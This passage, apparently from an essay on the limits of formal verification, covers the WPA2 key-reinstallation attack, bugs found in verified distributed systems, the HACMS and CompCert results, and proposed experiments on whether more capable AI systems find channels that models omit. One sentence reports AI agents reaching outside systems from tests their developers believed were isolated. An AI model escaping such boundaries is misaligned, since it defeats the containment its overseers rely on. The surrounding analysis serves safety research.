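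Vanhoef points out that the attack doesn't contradict the proofs, because the session key stays secret and the attacker can't impersonate either side during a handshake. The handshake proofs don't model when a device installs the key. The encryption proofs explicitly assumed that nonces never repeat, and the missing installation step made that assumption false. Dalrymple and colleagues value formal models for making assumptions explicit. This assumption was explicit for over a decade, but neither set of proofs established that it held.

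Ordinary use could hardly have revealed the problem, because reinstalling a key had no visible effect. Radio links often lose messages, so some laptops had presumably reinstalled keys by accident for years. The omission became dangerous when an attacker could cause the loss on purpose and listen to the traffic that followed.

Vanhoef reports that every Wi-Fi device was vulnerable to some variant of the attack. Windows and iOS were not vulnerable to the version described here because they refused repeated copies of message 3, which violates the standard. The attack was worse for some Linux and Android devices, which installed an all-zero key, apparently because a remark in the standard suggests clearing the key from memory after installing it.

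The first repairs also failed. Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures, and the standards body adopted slightly different ones. A year later, *Release the Kraken* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2018) showed that an attacker could still use messages from a power-saving sleep mode to force reinstallation of the group key. The paper recommended formally modelling the whole standard.

*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) presents the first model detailed enough to show the key-reinstallation attacks. The model includes key installation, sleep mode and encryption, and its attacker can exploit a reused nonce. Without the countermeasures, the prover finds the attacks. With certain countermeasures, it proves that the keys stay secret. This is a success for formal methods, but Cremers and colleagues already knew what kind of attack their model had to express.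 We can't tell from their result whether someone modelling the protocol without that knowledge would have included the sleep mode, which looks irrelevant to security.

### Bugs in verified distributed systems

Wi-Fi is one famous case, so it can't show how often proofs miss something. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three verified systems that spread data or computation over several servers and keep the copies consistent. They found 16 bugs in more than eight months of reading the code and running tests. One of their test programs duplicated network packets, interrupted writes to disk and produced spurious errors.

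| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verified protocols | 0 | – |
| Shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network and disk | 11 | A server applies an old update again when the network duplicates a packet |
| Verification tools | 3 | The tool can accept an incorrect program if a signal interrupts it |
| Specification | 2 | The specification doesn't require each request to take effect only once |

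Most of the shim bugs come from false assumptions about the surroundings, for example that a network read always returns a whole request. One bug lets a client put a line break inside a request, so the server treats one command as several. An ordinary client would rarely do this, but an attacker might well.

Another of the 11 appeared in code that the system had generated from verified code. If a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind and then tried to catch up, the function that listed the missing requests ran out of stack memory and crashed. The proof did not cover stack memory, much as seL4's proof of correctness did not cover time.

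Fonseca and colleagues tested one system's specification by changing seven lines of the system to switch off its protection against duplicate requests. The altered program still passed verification. The system's developers replied that they had known about the gap and that their definition of correctness didn't include this protection.

The locations of the bugs found partly reflect where the researchers looked, since they excluded the operating system, the hardware and the core of the verifier. But they searched specifically for protocol bugs and found none, whereas even mature unverified systems have many. Three research prototypes are too few to support precise conclusions, but that contrast is strong evidence that the proofs prevented protocol bugs.

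The unverified interface components where the bugs occurred typically had only a few hundred lines of code, and a toolkit that tests them detected 13 of the 16 bugs. The toolkit was built from those same bugs, so it would probably detect a smaller share in a new system. The system with the fewest unverified components had no interface bugs.

People did the searching in all of these cases. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had reached outside systems from tests the companies had believed were isolated. These incidents are evidence that current AI systems can cross a boundary their developers assumed was closed, but they are not evidence against any proof.

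### Verified components under attack

The best evidence on the other side comes from HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA in the 2010s to build vehicle software that hackers could not take over. Professional attackers easily took control of the original quadcopter. After researchers rebuilt its software with verified components, the attackers had six weeks and the full source code but failed to break in. On a helicopter, the testers started with control of a part of the onboard computer that didn't fly the aircraft. They could disrupt that part, but the verified seL4 kernel kept them out of the rest.

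Researchers have also tested C compilers with large numbers of automatically generated programs. They found hundreds of bugs in ordinary compilers, but no case in which the verified part of CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof, produced wrong code.

The WPA2 attack and the bugs in distributed systems lay outside what anyone had proved, as defenders of formal methods can point out. This had to be so, because the conclusion of a valid proof with true premises cannot fail. Any failure must come from a false premise, an omission or a mistake in the checking. People who think proofs make systems much safer and people who think a determined search always gets round them therefore both expect failures to lie outside the proofs. They disagree about how much effort it takes to find a way round, and whether the ways round ever run out.

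In HACMS, attackers who knew how the verified components worked tried for six weeks to get round them and failed. This is only modest evidence about what a longer or more capable search would find, since nobody published the attack on the Wi-Fi handshake until 12 years after its proof.

### Experiments that would separate the two views

Researchers could test whether search finds omitted channels by building physical rigs, such as tanks with hidden pipes, and leaving the hidden parts out of the model. They would give the same model and the same number of trials to a random tester, an optimiser and several AI systems of increasing ability. Suppose one plan in 10,000 sets off a hidden pipe. A random tester with 1,000 trials would set it off about 10% of the time. If the AI systems did so at about the same rate, failure rates from ordinary use would be a fair guide to how they behave. If the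 most capable system did so 90% of the time and the weaker ones less often, engineers would have to rely less on those rates with each new generation of AI.

The researchers can plant only what they can think of, so a second experiment would repeat Thompson's work with a written prediction. Before the search starts, engineers would list every influence they think could affect the result. Afterwards, investigators would find out which influences the successful designs depended on and count how many were missing from the list. Tracing those influences would be slow, since Bird and Layzell had trouble working out exactly how their own circuits operated.

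A fair comparison must also account for cost. In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a mailing-list reply about the distributed-systems study, Jones (2017) argued that the right question is which technique produces the most reliable software from the same resources. Two teams could build the same system with equal budgets, one using proofs and the other testing and review, and outside attackers could spend equal time on each. If the attackers broke into both equally quickly, by attacking the unproved parts of the verified system, the proofs would have added little protection against a search. HACMS can't settle this because it compared vehicles before and after an expensive rebuild, and some of the improvement may have come from the extra money and care.

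To find out whether attackers eventually run out of ways around a model, testers would have to attack one system repeatedly, repair it between attacks, and record how many hours each new break-in took. If successive break-ins took 10 hours, then 100, then 1,000, the repairs would be using up the omissions, but not if each took about 10 hours. In the Wi-Fi case the second round of attacks came much sooner than the first, but by then researchers knew where to look. ARIA's planned independent attacks on its projects' software could supply such data. Whenever a more capable AI system became available, testers would also have to run it against the repaired software, since the earlier record covers only weaker attackers.
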